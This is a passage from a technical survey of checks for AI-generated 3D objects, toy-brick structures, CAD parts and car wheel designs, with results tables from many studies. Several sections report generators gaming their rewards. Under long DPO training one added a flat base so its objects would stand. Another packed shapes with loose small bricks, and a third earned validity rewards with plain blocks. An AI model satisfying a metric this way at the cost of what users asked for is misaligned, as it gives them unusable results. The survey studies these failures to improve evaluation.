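where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and k is β multiplied by a weight for the noise level. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with improvements in place of scores. At the start, both improvements are zero and the formula gives the stable model a 50% chance of winning. Training raises that chance by improving the predictions for stable models more than those for unstable ones. When the chance reaches 95%, the pair has only about a tenth of its initial influence on the network.

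DPO can't learn from a picture if all four of its models stand or all four fall. If each model had an independent 23% chance of standing, about 35% of the pictures would be unusable. The true share is probably higher, because models made from the same picture tend to resemble each other.

Li and colleagues therefore propose direct reward optimization (DRO), which needs no pairs. Let o be 1 for a stable model and 0 for an unstable one. Leaving out a constant, DRO minimizes the average of

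(2o − 1) · w(t) · E(x),

where w(t) is again a weight for the noise level. The factor 2o − 1 is +1 for stable models and −1 for unstable ones, so training makes the network better at removing noise from stable shapes and worse at removing it from unstable shapes.

In DRO, unlike in DPO, an example's influence doesn't fade as training succeeds, because the predictions for an unstable shape can always get worse, which lowers the total further. The derivation assumes that training ends before the generator has moved too far from its starting point, so training has to stop in time. Li and colleagues ran DRO for 4,000 steps and DPO for 8,000.

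### More objects stand, and their shapes remain accurate

The researchers tested the generators on 65 objects kept out of the training data, using 12 pictures of each. They also trained a version of TRELLIS only to imitate the 72,000 stable models.

| Training | Objects that stand | Average final tilt | Chamfer distance (lower is better) | F-score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond original TRELLIS | 85.1% | 14.1° | 0.0485 | 73.12 |
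| Imitating stable models only | 89.5% | 10.2° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° | 0.0480 | 73.62 |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |

With DRO, about 8 of 780 objects fell, down from about 116. Imitation removed fewer than a third of the failures. Li and colleagues suggest that the generator needs to train on unstable objects as well as stable ones to learn what distinguishes them.

The last two columns show how closely each object matches the original. The F-score combines the share of the generated surface that lies close to the original with the share of the original that lies close to the generated surface. Neither DPO nor DRO made the match worse. The scores for imitation and DRO are identical to the last digit, which is unlikely for two generators trained differently, so one row may be a copying error. This makes the improvement in shape under DRO less certain than the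 improvement in stability.

The generator became much better at making objects stand without copying their shapes much more accurately. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between shape accuracy and final tilt in 800 TRELLIS models. A motorcycle's kickstand makes up very little of its surface, so a copy without one can have an excellent Chamfer distance and still fall over. Selecting models for shape accuracy alone would therefore do little to make them stand.

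Motorcycles remained difficult even after training. On photographs of real motorcycles on their kickstands, DSO raised the share of models that stood from 44.4% to 58.1%, compared with a rise from 67.5% to 85.0% for alarm clocks. The researchers picked these two categories because TRELLIS struggled with them, and used only 30 photographs of each.

The method doesn't need much data or any existing 3D models. With DPO, training on a sixteenth of the training set, about 19,000 models, gave results comparable to training on the full set. In another test, where an image generator supplied all the pictures, 97.6% of the objects stood after DRO training. But the original generator has to produce some stable objects, or there is nothing for training to reinforce.

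### Correcting one object at a time

Earlier methods adjusted each object individually. *Atlas3D* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) generates a rough shape from a text prompt, then refines it to reduce the object's final tilt while keeping the shape close to the prompt. The refinement uses a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change to each point on the surface would affect the tilt.

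It also penalizes a shape if tilting it slightly would lower its center of mass. An upside-down cone can balance on its tip in a simulation where nothing disturbs it, but any tilt lowers its center of mass and gravity pulls it over. Tilting a cube raises its center of mass, so gravity pulls it back.

*Physically Compatible 3D Object Modeling from a Single Image* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents PhysComp, a method that starts with a finished 3D model. It shifts the center of mass toward a point above the support area while requiring the forces inside the object to balance its weight, so it can also account for soft materials that sag. On models from five generators, it raised the share that stood from 7–33% to 72–92%.

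Li and colleagues compared both methods with DSO. Because PhysComp was slow on their computers, they ran it only on 11 objects that had been difficult for TRELLIS.

| Test objects | Method | Runs that produced an object | Share of those that stood | Average time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 | Atlas3D | 95.4% | 69.4% | 2 hours |
| All 65 | DSO with DRO | 100% | 99.0% | 10 seconds |
| 11 difficult | TRELLIS | 100% | 54.5% | 10 seconds |
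| 11 difficult | TRELLIS, then PhysComp | 46.2% | 80.3% | 15 minutes for PhysComp |
| 11 difficult | DSO with DPO | 100% | 82.6% | 10 seconds |
| 11 difficult | DSO with DRO | 100% | 95.5% | 10 seconds |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Atlas3D can't use pictures, so it worked from written descriptions and made only one object for each. PhysComp was limited to 30 minutes per run and took far longer than the 80 seconds its developers had reported. It produced a standing object only 37% of the time if runs without a result count as failures, but a user could keep the original model whenever PhysComp failed. Its results also matched the targets less well than the unmodified TRELLIS models did, with an F-score of 53.7 compared with 72.5.

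However, Atlas3D has better evidence from real objects. Chen and colleagues printed eight figures made with their method and eight made without it, and ten people tried to stand each figure on a table five times. They succeeded in 92% of attempts with the Atlas3D figures and 7% with the others. Li and colleagues show photographs of printed DSO objects standing up but don't report a success rate.

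### The generator that added a base

Li and colleagues also continued DPO training for longer than usual. The objects became even more stable, but their shapes became much less accurate. Eventually the generator started adding a flat structure underneath them to stop them from toppling.

A slab extending 4 centimeters from the middle would hold up even the solid dragon, whose center of mass is 2.5 centimeters out. The simulator's result would be correct, but the dragon would no longer match the picture. Whether this matters depends on the request. Many figurines come with a base, but a motorcycle is supposed to rest on its wheels and kickstand.

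DPO discourages such changes by measuring every improvement against the original generator, with β controlling how far the new one can drift. This evidently didn't prevent the added base during long training. The DRO formula makes no comparison with the original generator, so stopping early matters even more. Li and colleagues also limited training to a small set of added parameters in the part of TRELLIS that makes the coarse shape. A developer can monitor accuracy during training and stop when it starts to fall, if there are some original shapes to compare with.

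Human raters could help by choosing among the objects that stand, because a slab under a motorcycle is obvious in a picture. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a cheaper way to get such judgments by averaging an image reward model's scores for a 3D object seen from several viewpoints. If the model compared these views with the request, it might penalize the slab, but it would give the solid and hollow dragons the same score because their outsides are identical.

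As with open meshes, a developer could leave the generator as it is and regenerate any object that falls. If attempts were independent, TRELLIS would need an average of 1.2 attempts per standing object on the test pictures and 2.3 on the motorcycles. The generator wouldn't learn to add bases, however. Training is more useful for objects that almost always fall, provided that at least a few stand.

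### What the simulation leaves out

Li and colleagues' simulation treats each object as rigid and uniformly dense. But printed objects often vary in density, because printers usually fill thick parts with a sparse lattice to save plastic, while thin parts come out nearly solid.

Suppose another dragon has a thick body of 100 cubic centimeters directly above the middle of its base, and a thin neck and head of 20 cubic centimeters centered 9 centimeters forward. With uniform density, its center of mass is 20 × 9/120 = 1.5 centimeters forward of the middle, so it stands on a base that extends 2 centimeters forward. If the printer fills the body to 40% of full density but prints the neck and head solid, the center of mass moves to 20 × 9/60 = 3 centimeters forward, and the dragon falls. Developers could avoid this by simulating the object with the printer's actual fill settings.

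The simulation also starts with the object exactly upright on flat ground. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of a generated goose, one made with the penalty for a falling center of mass and one without. Both stood every time when they started exactly upright, so that test could not distinguish them. With random tilts of up to 0.02 radians, or about 1 degree, around each horizontal axis, the version with the penalty stood in 99% of trials and the other in 71%. With tilts of up to about 5 degrees, the figures were 40% and 23%.

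The hollow dragon has a similar weakness. Its center of mass is only 0.5 centimeters inside the edge of the base. If the center of mass is 10 centimeters high, the dragon tips over at about 3 degrees. It would pass the simulation but fail the requirement to stay upright on a 5-degree slope. Developers could test for this by starting each simulation from several slightly tilted positions.

A chair or table also has to remain stable while someone uses it. *HSImul3R* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs furniture and people from photographs and simulates them together. It retrains a generator called MIDI with DSO, then with its own version of DSO, which also rewards objects that stay stable in use.

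| Generator | Object stands alone | Stable in use, easy scenes | Stable in use, medium scenes | Stable in use, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDI | 79.2% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 5.2% |
| MIDI with DSO | 87.2% | 38.8% | 25.9% | 7.9% |
| HSImul3R | 91.5% | 53.7% | 30.6% | 13.9% |

Training objects to stand alone also made them somewhat more stable in use, but most scenes still failed. A scene also counted as a failure if the simulated person ended up standing apart from the furniture, so the furniture wasn't always at fault. Even so, the large difference between the columns shows that an object's ability to stand alone is a poor guide to its stability in use.

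### Simpler rewards for stability

Some newer systems improve stability without simulating it during training. *RAPP3R* (2026) reconstructs scenes from images and rewards physical plausibility, partly to avoid objects that float or pass through each other. In a simulation afterwards, 91.0% of its objects were stable, compared with 89.6% for SAM3D, a competing system, and 82.6% for a version of RAPP3R without the plausibility rewards. These figures aren't comparable with those for DSO because the failure criteria differ. In RAPP3R's test, an object failed if it moved 5 centimeters or turned 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees).

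But simple measures have limits. *StackGen3D* (2026) generates stacks of blocks from silhouettes and ranks them by a quick calculation of how much the boxes around the blocks overlap. Choosing the best of ten improved stability by 27.1% over generating only one. Blocks that don't overlap can still be out of balance, though, and with more than ten candidates, stability didn't consistently improve even as the overlap kept shrinking.

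### Toy bricks that hold together

Toy bricks have a different stability problem because they grip one another. Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced BrickGPT, a language model that designs structures one brick at a time, in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*. They trained it on most of a collection of more than 47,000 structures that had all passed a stability calculation, and kept the rest for testing.

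The calculation looks for a set of forces that keeps every brick still, with no net force or turning effect on any of them. Friction between the studs can hold a brick in place, but only up to a limit F, which the researchers set at 0.98 newtons. If D is the largest friction force a brick needs, its score is

s = (F − D)/F.

A brick that needs 0.49 newtons scores 0.5. A brick scores 0 if it needs the full 0.98 newtons or more, or if no set of forces can hold it still. A structure counts as stable only if every brick scores above 0, so a strong connection in one place can't make up for a failed one elsewhere.

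BrickGPT immediately replaces any brick that overlaps another or lies outside the building area. When the structure is complete, it runs the stability calculation. If any bricks are unstable, it removes the first of them and everything added after it, then continues from there. Pun and colleagues didn't check stability after every brick because many good designs are unstable until they are finished.

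Without either safeguard, only 12.8% of the structures generated for 250 test prompts were valid and stable, although the model had trained entirely on stable examples. Replacing invalid bricks raised this to 24.0%, and also removing unstable bricks raised it to 98.8%. The median structure needed two rounds of removal and took 41 seconds. Imitating stable examples was therefore not enough for most structures, much as it did not fix most of TRELLIS's failures.

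The structures sit on a fixed baseplate, so the calculation tests whether they hold together, not whether they would topple without it. A flat base counted as cheating in DSO, but here it is part of the task.

*Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) moved the checks into training. Its system, STABLE, receives a target shape and earns points for matching it, connecting the bricks into one structure, and laying upper bricks across the joints between lower ones. It loses points when bricks overlap. After training, STABLE needs no simulator and takes about 58 seconds per structure, while BrickGPT with its checks took 895 seconds in the same tests.

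When Xu and colleagues removed the rewards for connecting and overlapping the joints, the system matched the target shapes better but built much weaker structures.

| Rewards | Shape match (1 is perfect) | Connectivity (1 is best) | Upper bricks that span a joint | Average number of bricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.907 | 0.97 | 72% | 217 |
| Shape and no collisions | 0.978 | 0.46 | 7% | 387 |

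The system had learned to fill the shape with many of the smallest bricks, but many of them weren't attached to the rest of the structure. From a distance these structures would look more accurate, so raters judging the overall shape might well prefer them.

With all four rewards, STABLE received a perfect average stability score in a simulation run after generation. But the paper also reports a "connected rate" of 49%, apparently the share of structures with no loose bricks, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score. Pun and colleagues report that the force calculation takes about 0.35 seconds for a typical structure of fewer than 200 bricks. A developer could therefore run it on every finished design, even if generation no longer requires it.

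## CAD parts checked for fit and manufacture

Toy bricks come in standard sizes that fit together, but a language model designing machine parts has to choose every dimension itself. A part that stands up in a simulator may still have holes too small for its screws.

### A bracket as a program

Language models usually make CAD parts by writing short programs. Many researchers use CadQuery, a Python library whose commands resemble the steps a designer takes in CAD software, such as sketching an outline, extending it into a solid, and drilling holes.

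Suppose a user asks for an L-shaped steel bracket. Each leg should be 40 mm long, 30 mm wide and 2 mm thick, with a hole in the middle for an M4 screw, which is 4 mm across. The model might write:

```
import cadquery as cq

outline = [(0, 0), (40, 0), (40, 2), (2, 2), (2, 40), (0, 40)]
part = cq.Workplane("XZ").polyline(outline).close().extrude(30)
part = part.faces("<Z").workplane(centerOption="CenterOfMass").hole(4.5)
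part = part.faces("<X").workplane(centerOption="CenterOfMass").hole(4.5)
```

The program draws the L and extends it by 30 mm, then drills a 4.5 mm hole through each leg. The result is a boundary representation, which describes the part by its exact faces, edges and corners. Each hole is a single cylindrical face with an exact diameter that software can read directly, whereas a mesh would represent it as a ring of flat facets.

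| What to check | How the bracket could fail | How software can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | The program tries to round a 2 mm edge with a 3 mm radius and stops with an error | Run it |
| The solid is valid | A 0.1 mm gap separates the legs, so the bracket is in two pieces | Count the solids |
| The dimensions match | One leg is 35 mm long instead of 40 | Measure the leg |
| The parts fit together | The holes are exactly 4 mm wide, which leaves no room for the screws | Subtract the screw's width from the hole's |
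| A process can make it | A hole lies 1 mm from the bend and stretches when a machine bends the sheet | Compare the distance with the minimum for that process |

*Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) describes a system that scores each part on several such checks as well as on its looks, then lets the model correct its work for up to four rounds.

### Judging parts from pictures

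Much of the evaluation of CAD generators still relies on pictures. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators on 600 designs in four tiers. The first three tiers increase in geometric difficulty, and software compares each result with a reference part. The fourth tier has 100 real-world designs, such as medical devices and consumer products. For these, the vision-language model GLM-4.6V uses eight renderings of the outside of each generated part to score it from 0 to 10 on questions about its features, including functional ones.

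Three engineering students scored a sample of the same parts to check the AI judge. They ranked the generators in broadly the same order as the judge did, but they saw the same eight pictures, which may not show whether a screw would fit. If one leg of the bracket were 500 pixels long in a picture, a hole with no room for the screw would be 50 pixels wide instead of the correct 56.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pictures show little about internal structures, exact dimensions or how parts relate, so they limited the fourth tier to single solids without hidden mechanisms. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means the judging method determined which designs the benchmark could include.

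The scores also leave out programs that produced no part. MiniMax M2.1 had the highest average on three of the five feature questions, although 81% of its programs failed. Only 17% of Gemini 3 Flash's programs failed, but it had some of the lowest feature scores.

Developers have also used visual feedback for training, as with CADFusion, a CAD generator from 2025 that learns from it through DPO. In *BRepCLIP* (Usama, Stricker and colleagues, 2026), five CAD designers looked at renderings and scored how well parts from seven generators matched their descriptions. CADFusion scored highest of the seven, with 5.5 out of 10, while the reference parts scored 9.7. Usama and colleagues warn that a part can look correct in a rendering but lack holes or have the wrong edges.

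CADFusion did much worse in *Text2CAD-Bench*, where 51% to 70% of its outputs were invalid, depending on the tier and style of the request. The valid ones overlapped with the reference parts by only 3% to 5% on average, measured as the volume two parts share divided by the volume they cover together. Visual training isn't necessarily the cause, because an older generator, Text2CAD, overlapped with the references by only 3% to 8%, though it almost always produced a valid solid. Both may have done poorly because the requests differed from their training data.

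### Tests written for each request

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces pictures with small programs that each measure one property of the finished part and return pass or fail. For the bracket, one test might count the cylindrical faces and another check that each hole is centered on its leg. A part passes only if it passes every test. A designer or a model can choose anything the request leaves open, because the tests don't compare the part with a single correct shape.

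A language model writes the tests from the request. To find gaps in the tests, another model makes several broken versions, called mutants, of a correct part, for example by removing a hole or moving it off center. If a mutant passes every test, or the correct part fails one, the first model revises the tests, for up to four rounds. The benchmark has 5,937 tests for 200 parts. Each part has a general request and a detailed one that adds dimensions and proportions, and each request has about 15 tests.

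Mallis and colleagues then ran the tests on new mutants that had not been used in the revisions. The revised tests caught 73% of these mutants for general requests, up from 55%, and 79% for detailed ones, up from 64%. More than a fifth of the deliberate faults still passed every test.

The researchers also let models write and run their own tests while designing a part. The table shows the share of these parts that passed all the benchmark's tests.

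| Feedback during design | GPT-5.2, detailed requests | GPT-5.2, general requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6, detailed requests | Claude Sonnet 4.6, general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 48.0% | 69.5% | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Error messages and four pictures of the part | 48.5% | 69.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| The model's own tests | 50.0% | 72.0% | 59.0% | 76.5% |
| The model's own tests and measurements taken along the way | 51.5% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 81.0% |

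Adding pictures made a difference of one part in 200. Tests and measurements helped more, particularly for Claude. In one example, a test showed that two pieces meant to form a single solid were separate, and the model moved them until they overlapped.

On detailed requests, parts made by the best version of Claude met 90% of their requirements on average, but only 62.5% of the parts met all of them. A reward based on the average would therefore be high even though more than a third of the parts failed at least one requirement.

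To compare the tests with human judgment, five postgraduate researchers examined 125 generated parts. They opened each part in the CAD program FreeCAD, inspected its geometry, and decided whether it met the request. By majority vote, they accepted 98 parts and rejected 27. The researchers then calculated how often each automatic score would rank a randomly chosen accepted part above a randomly chosen rejected one, which guessing would do half the time.

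| Automatic score | Accepted part ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Share of requirements met, according to CADTests | 84.8% |
| CADFusion's visual judge | 68.0% |
| Chamfer distance from a reference part | 67.4% |
| CLIP, which compares pictures with text | 59% |

The tests matched the experts' verdicts much more often than the visual judge did, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 rejected parts. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (kappa = 0.53). When a test disagrees with most experts, the test may be right, because a person can overlook a hole that is slightly off center.

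The tests can also be too strict. One published example is for a three-step pedestal, made by stacking three rectangles of decreasing size and extending the outline into a solid. Two of its tests require exactly 10 flat faces and exactly 24 edges. Those counts are correct for a staircase with a straight back, but a pedestal with each rectangle centered on the one below has 14 faces and 36 edges, so it fails even though the request allows it. The reference part was presumably a staircase, so checking the tests against it couldn't reveal this fault. Checking them against a second correct part with a different shape would have revealed it.

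### Whether the parts fit together

CADTests covers single parts, whereas *MUSE*, the benchmark that requires watertight solids, also tests whether parts fit together. It has 106 designs, including chairs, tables and business card holders. Each request comes with a list of the parts, which of them connect, and how, for example by interlocking. Where a joint needs a gap, the list also gives the gap's intended size and allowed range.

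Software first matches the generated solids to the expected parts by position, size and number of faces. It then looks for joints between them. For a rectangular peg in a slot, the clearance in each direction is

clearance = slot width − peg width.

A 20.0 mm peg in a 20.3 mm slot has a clearance of 0.3 mm. With a negative clearance, the peg would be too wide for the slot, and with a clearance of 2 mm, the joint would wobble.

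Dong and colleagues gave each model one attempt per design. The scores for parts, connections and joint types fall if the model leaves something out or adds something that shouldn't be there.

| Check | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs and produces a part | 99% | 77% |
| All solids are valid and don't overlap | 90% | 66% |
| The right parts are present | 90% | 69% |
| The right parts connect | 86% | 59% |
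| The joints are of the right type | 74% | 49% |
| The design appears to suit its purpose | 87% | 52% |
| The design appears stable and strong | 85% | 53% |
| Passes all checks | 58% | 35% |

GPT-6 Astra was the best of the 16 models tested. Its code failed to run for only one of the 106 designs, but 45 designs failed at least one check. Testing only whether the code ran would have missed nearly all of these failures.

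Even joints of the correct type may not fit. GPT-6 Astra's clearances differed from the intended ones by 0.33 mm on average. If the intended clearance is 0.3 mm, an error of that size could close the gap or double it. The average covers only joints that the software could find and measure, which favors models that make few measurable joints. MiniMax-M2.7 had the smallest average error, 0.20 mm, but scored only 2% for joint types.

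Some dimensional errors are also hard to see. GPT-5.5's median design had the right number of holes, but some designs had holes that were too shallow. Holes 5 mm and 10 mm deep have the same outline from above.

The two rows about purpose and strength still depend on pictures. A vision-language model examines line drawings from four viewpoints, with hidden edges shown as dashed lines. On 20 designs, scores from three such models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 with the average scores of four people. Dong and colleagues describe these scores as visual assessments, not physical validation.

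### Small errors and engineering drawings

A check against a reference part can also miss an important error, depending on what it measures. If the model omits one of the bracket's holes, the leg missing that hole can't be screwed to anything, but the bracket still overlaps with the correct one by 99.3%. This is because a 4.5 mm hole in 2 mm steel removes very little metal.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, attribute this to how much of the part each measure covers. Halving an error's size in every direction reduces its volume to an eighth, its surface area to a quarter, and its outline length to a half. Measures based on volume therefore give small errors very little weight. Chamfer distance compares surfaces but does no better, because it also depends on how far apart they are, and that distance usually shrinks with the error.

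DrawScore compares outlines instead. Software draws the generated part and the reference from the front, the top and the right, with hidden lines included, as in an engineering drawing. A point on a line that lies a distance d from the nearest matching line receives a penalty of

1 − exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where σ is 0.5% of the diagonal of a box around the part, or about 0.32 mm for the bracket. A line that is 0.32 mm out of place loses 39% of its credit, and one that is 1 mm out loses 99%. The software combines the penalties for missing and extra lines in each view. The final score is the lowest of the three, so two perfect views can't make up for a bad one. In the view that faces the bracket's missing hole, the circle accounts for about 8% of the visible line length, compared with 0.7% of the volume.

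Chen and colleagues applied both measures to 1,188 parts from existing CAD agents. Of the 1,007 parts with at least 95% overlap in volume, 190 (18.9%) had a DrawScore below 95%. Only 10 of the 827 parts with a DrawScore of at least 95% had an overlap below 95%. Part of this difference arises because DrawScore penalizes small errors more heavily, but the researchers also found local mistakes when they inspected parts that scored low only on DrawScore.

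They also used several measures as rewards to train a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tested it on 153 new parts. All the scores except the share of valid parts run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The surface match is an F-score like the one in the DSO experiments, but it also accounts for which way each surface faces.

| Training reward | Valid parts | Volume overlap | Surface match | DrawScore |
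|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after imitation | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.242 |
| Valid solid only | 86.9% | 0.358 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Volume overlap | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.407 | 0.263 |
| DrawScore | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.369 | 0.272 |
| Valid solid, then DrawScore | 90.2% | 0.446 | 0.369 | 0.244 |

When the model was rewarded only for producing valid solids, it produced more of them, but their surfaces and outlines matched the references less closely. A plain block is a valid solid, so this reward gives the model no reason to attempt a difficult hole. Developers need to combine a validity check with a measure of whether the part is what the user asked for.

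Training on DrawScore improved every measure, but training on volume overlap did better on three of the four in the table. DrawScore may therefore be more useful for finding errors in nearly finished parts than for training a weak model, whose parts often have the wrong overall shape. *CAD-Coder* (2025) also uses a geometric reward to train a model to write CadQuery programs, so a developer who has reference parts can train without visual ratings.

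DrawScore needs a reference part or drawing, which a user with a new idea won't have. If the user starts from a drawing, software can compare several attempts with it and keep the closest match. In a test on 20 difficult parts, choosing among up to eight attempts this way raised the average overlap only from 52.4% to 53.4%, while always choosing the attempt with the highest overlap would have given 71.9%.

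### Rules for bending sheet metal

A bracket can match its drawing exactly and still be impossible to make. Workshops often make brackets by cutting a flat metal sheet and bending it in a machine, where a punch presses the metal into a die. *SheetGen*, by Wittig Adão, Li and colleagues, describes a program that designs parts for this process. The user specifies flat rectangles and the positions of the screw holes. The program, which isn't an AI model, then systematically tries ways of connecting the rectangles, following rules that engineers already use.

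Three of the rules are manufacturing requirements. The metal on each side of a bend, called a flange, must be long enough to rest on the die, or the part will distort. Holes must be far enough from the bend to keep their shape. Bends must be gradual enough that the metal is unlikely to crack. Other rules are preferences, such as using as few bends as possible, making them right angles, and connecting surfaces by a direct path so that loads don't concentrate in one place.

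The program applies these rules at different stages. Before it generates anything, it moves edges outward if they are too close to a hole. While it builds a connection, it adds flanges of the required length. Afterwards, it discards connections with bends that are too sharp. Correcting a shape in advance preserves designs that a final check would have rejected.

To find out whether a workshop could make the parts, the researchers first rebuilt them in Onshape, a commercial CAD program. If a flange is too short, Onshape cuts notches to relieve the stress, and the researchers counted any part with such notches as a failure. They then simulated the bending of the remaining parts in TruTops Boost, an industrial program. A part failed if the simulation reported an error, unless the only error was a tool collision that a different tool would avoid.

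| Task | Compared with | Comparison parts that passed | SheetGen parts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect two surfaces with three screw holes | The same program without the rules | 4 of 10 (40%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Connect seven surfaces | An earlier generator | 0 of 2 | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| Bracket for mounting a cylinder | Engineering students | 10 of 14 (71%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |

In the first task, the rules raised both the number and the share of usable parts. One rule splits a surface with several screw holes into separate pieces, which gives the program more edges to connect and so more designs to try.

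The pass rates for different tasks aren't comparable, because some shapes are easier to bend than others. The students were also CAD novices who had attended a two-day workshop on the same design knowledge. They took six to eight hours each, while the program produced all 25 brackets in less than seven seconds. Wittig Adão and colleagues present the comparison with students as a check that the results are plausible, not as proof that the program designs better than people. The students' designs were more varied and included ideas the program had no rule for generating.

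Every SheetGen part obeyed every rule in the program, so the 10 failures in the first task came from requirements that the rules didn't cover. Most of these failures were collisions between the part and the bending tools. For example, a flange already bent upward may hit the punch during the next bend. The rules reduce the number of failures, but a workshop still needs the simulation to find the rest.

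People comparing pictures probably wouldn't apply these rules. A bracket with a slightly longer flange looks no better than one with a flange that is too short, and may look clumsier. As with the household objects that would print badly, judging the shape takes knowledge of a particular manufacturing process, since a 3D printer could easily make the bracket with the short flange.

### Assembly order and physical tests

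Simulating each bend in turn shows whether a machine can produce the finished shape. *MUSE* checks the assembled design but doesn't simulate assembly to test whether each part can reach its position without hitting another. For example, a box might have a screw that someone has to tighten from the inside. In the finished file, the screw fits its hole and the lid fits the box, but nobody can reach the screw once the lid is on. Software would have to simulate the movement of every part and tool to catch this problem.

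Strength also needs a separate check. Wittig Adão and colleagues left out finite-element analysis partly because an engineer can strengthen a sheet metal part with thicker metal without changing its form. But thicker metal may need longer flanges, so the engineer would have to check the bends again. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) describes agents that use the results of such an analysis to revise their designs.

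Nobody has built the reference designs in *MUSE*, and SheetGen's pass rates come from simulated bending. Both evaluations are forms of analysis, one of the four verification methods NASA describes, and a physical test could give a different result. Suppose a design has 0.3 mm of clearance between a peg and its slot, but the user's 3D printer makes pegs 0.2 mm too wide and slots 0.2 mm too narrow. The printed peg would be 0.1 mm wider than its slot. The developer could measure the error by printing one small joint, then increase the clearance in every design meant for that printer.

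## Car wheels chosen by preference after engineering checks

The CAD benchmarks check a part after a model has designed it. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) at Toyota Central R&D Labs and AIST, a Japanese national research institute, ran the engineering checks on car wheels first and asked people to choose afterwards. They tested whether this order helps people find the wheel they are looking for.

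The wheels come from a drawing program, not from a generative AI model. The program draws one spoke along a curve from the hub to the rim, then repeats it around the wheel. Nine adjustable numbers define the spoke. Four bend the curve, two shift the spoke, one turns it, and two set its width. Each number can take four, five or seven values, which gives 2,450,000 combinations.

Many of these combinations are geometrically impossible. The width changes at a steady rate along the spoke, so a spoke that starts 6 centimeters wide and narrows by 12 centimeters over its length would have zero width at the halfway point and negative width after it.

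### Four rules and a calculation

Four geometric rules remove the designs that are plainly impossible:

- both ends of the spoke must lie inside the hub or the rim
- the width can't be negative
- the spoke can't stick out past the outer edge of the rim
- the curve can't cross itself

The width rule alone excludes 12 of the 49 possible pairs of width settings, or 600,000 designs.

The researchers also ran a finite-element analysis of aluminum wheels with 5 to 10 copies of each spoke. They fixed the hub in place, pressed on the whole outer rim with 1 megapascal (about ten times atmospheric pressure), and calculated how the wheel would respond. After the rules and the analysis, 30,502 designs remained, about one in 80.

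The analysis set no limit on stress or deformation. A design stayed in if the software could calculate both for all six wheels. This removed shapes so badly formed that the calculation failed, but a wheel that bent far too much could still pass. Owaki and colleagues describe the load as a simplified stand-in, meant for early design work.

### A smaller space to search

The nine settings are hard to search because a small change to one can transform the wheel, and very different combinations can look almost the same. The researchers therefore trained one neural network to summarize pictures of the spokes, and a second to compress each summary, together with the nine settings, into a few numbers. Five numbers worked better than three or four. Both networks were trained only on the 30,502 wheels that passed the engineering checks.

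The second network can also reserve one of its numbers for a physical property. Training adds a penalty of (z − y)², where z is the reserved number and y is the property, measured in advance for every design. The reserved number tracked stiffness, peak stress and weight with correlations of about 0.99 or higher. A designer who wanted a lighter wheel than usual could search only the lighter half of the range. In simulations, this led more quickly to wheels with the right shape and property.

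The researchers used preferential Bayesian optimization to search the space. The system shows four wheels, and the person picks one. The system uses the choices so far to estimate how much the person would like every other wheel, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then shows four more, favoring wheels that the person will probably like or whose estimates are highly uncertain.

### Compression helped only after screening

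The first test used a simulated person who always picked the wheel whose spoke overlapped most with a target. Owaki and colleagues ran 20 rounds of choices for each of 100 targets, ten times over, in three design spaces. The five-number space learned from designs that passed screening gave closer matches and more valid wheels than the original nine settings. A compressed space learned without screening did worse than the original on both measures. About 99% of the possible designs had failed the screening, so a network trained on all of them mostly learns to describe unusable wheels.

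Forty people then did the same task, each searching for ten target wheels in both the original space and the screened five-number space, with 20 rounds per target. Half started with the original space and half with the screened one. Their final wheels matched the targets better in the screened space, and more of them were valid. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. For eight of the ten targets, the closest match anyone reached came from the screened space. People also chose slightly faster there, taking 5.5 seconds per choice instead of 5.8.

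The screened space still contained invalid wheels, because the network also generates wheels in between those that passed screening, and a wheel halfway between two valid ones may be invalid. The study counted a wheel as valid if it met the four geometric rules, so the results don't show how many of the suggested wheels would have passed the finite-element analysis. A developer would need to run all the checks again on the wheel the person finally chose.

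The task was to match a target wheel rather than choose a favorite. Owaki and colleagues used matching because it has a right answer to measure against, and they acknowledge that designers often start without a clear goal and change their minds as they work. All the targets also came from the 30,502 wheels that passed the engineering checks, so the comparison favored the screened space. Someone who wanted a wheel that the rules exclude could have found it only in the original space.

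The load was also unrealistic. A wheel on a road carries most of its load where the tire meets the ground, and it has to survive corners, potholes and years of repeated stress. The researchers left all of this out, and they warn against treating a wheel as validated because it passed their screening.

### Learning the requirement during the search

Developers can screen designs in advance only if they can run the check on a very large number of them. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cases where each check is slow. The system starts with all designs and learns which ones are likely to pass while it learns what the person likes.

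In each round, the system shows two designs, the person picks one, and software checks both. To decide which pair to show next, the system gives every possible pair a score of

(chance that both designs pass) × (expected appeal of the better one).

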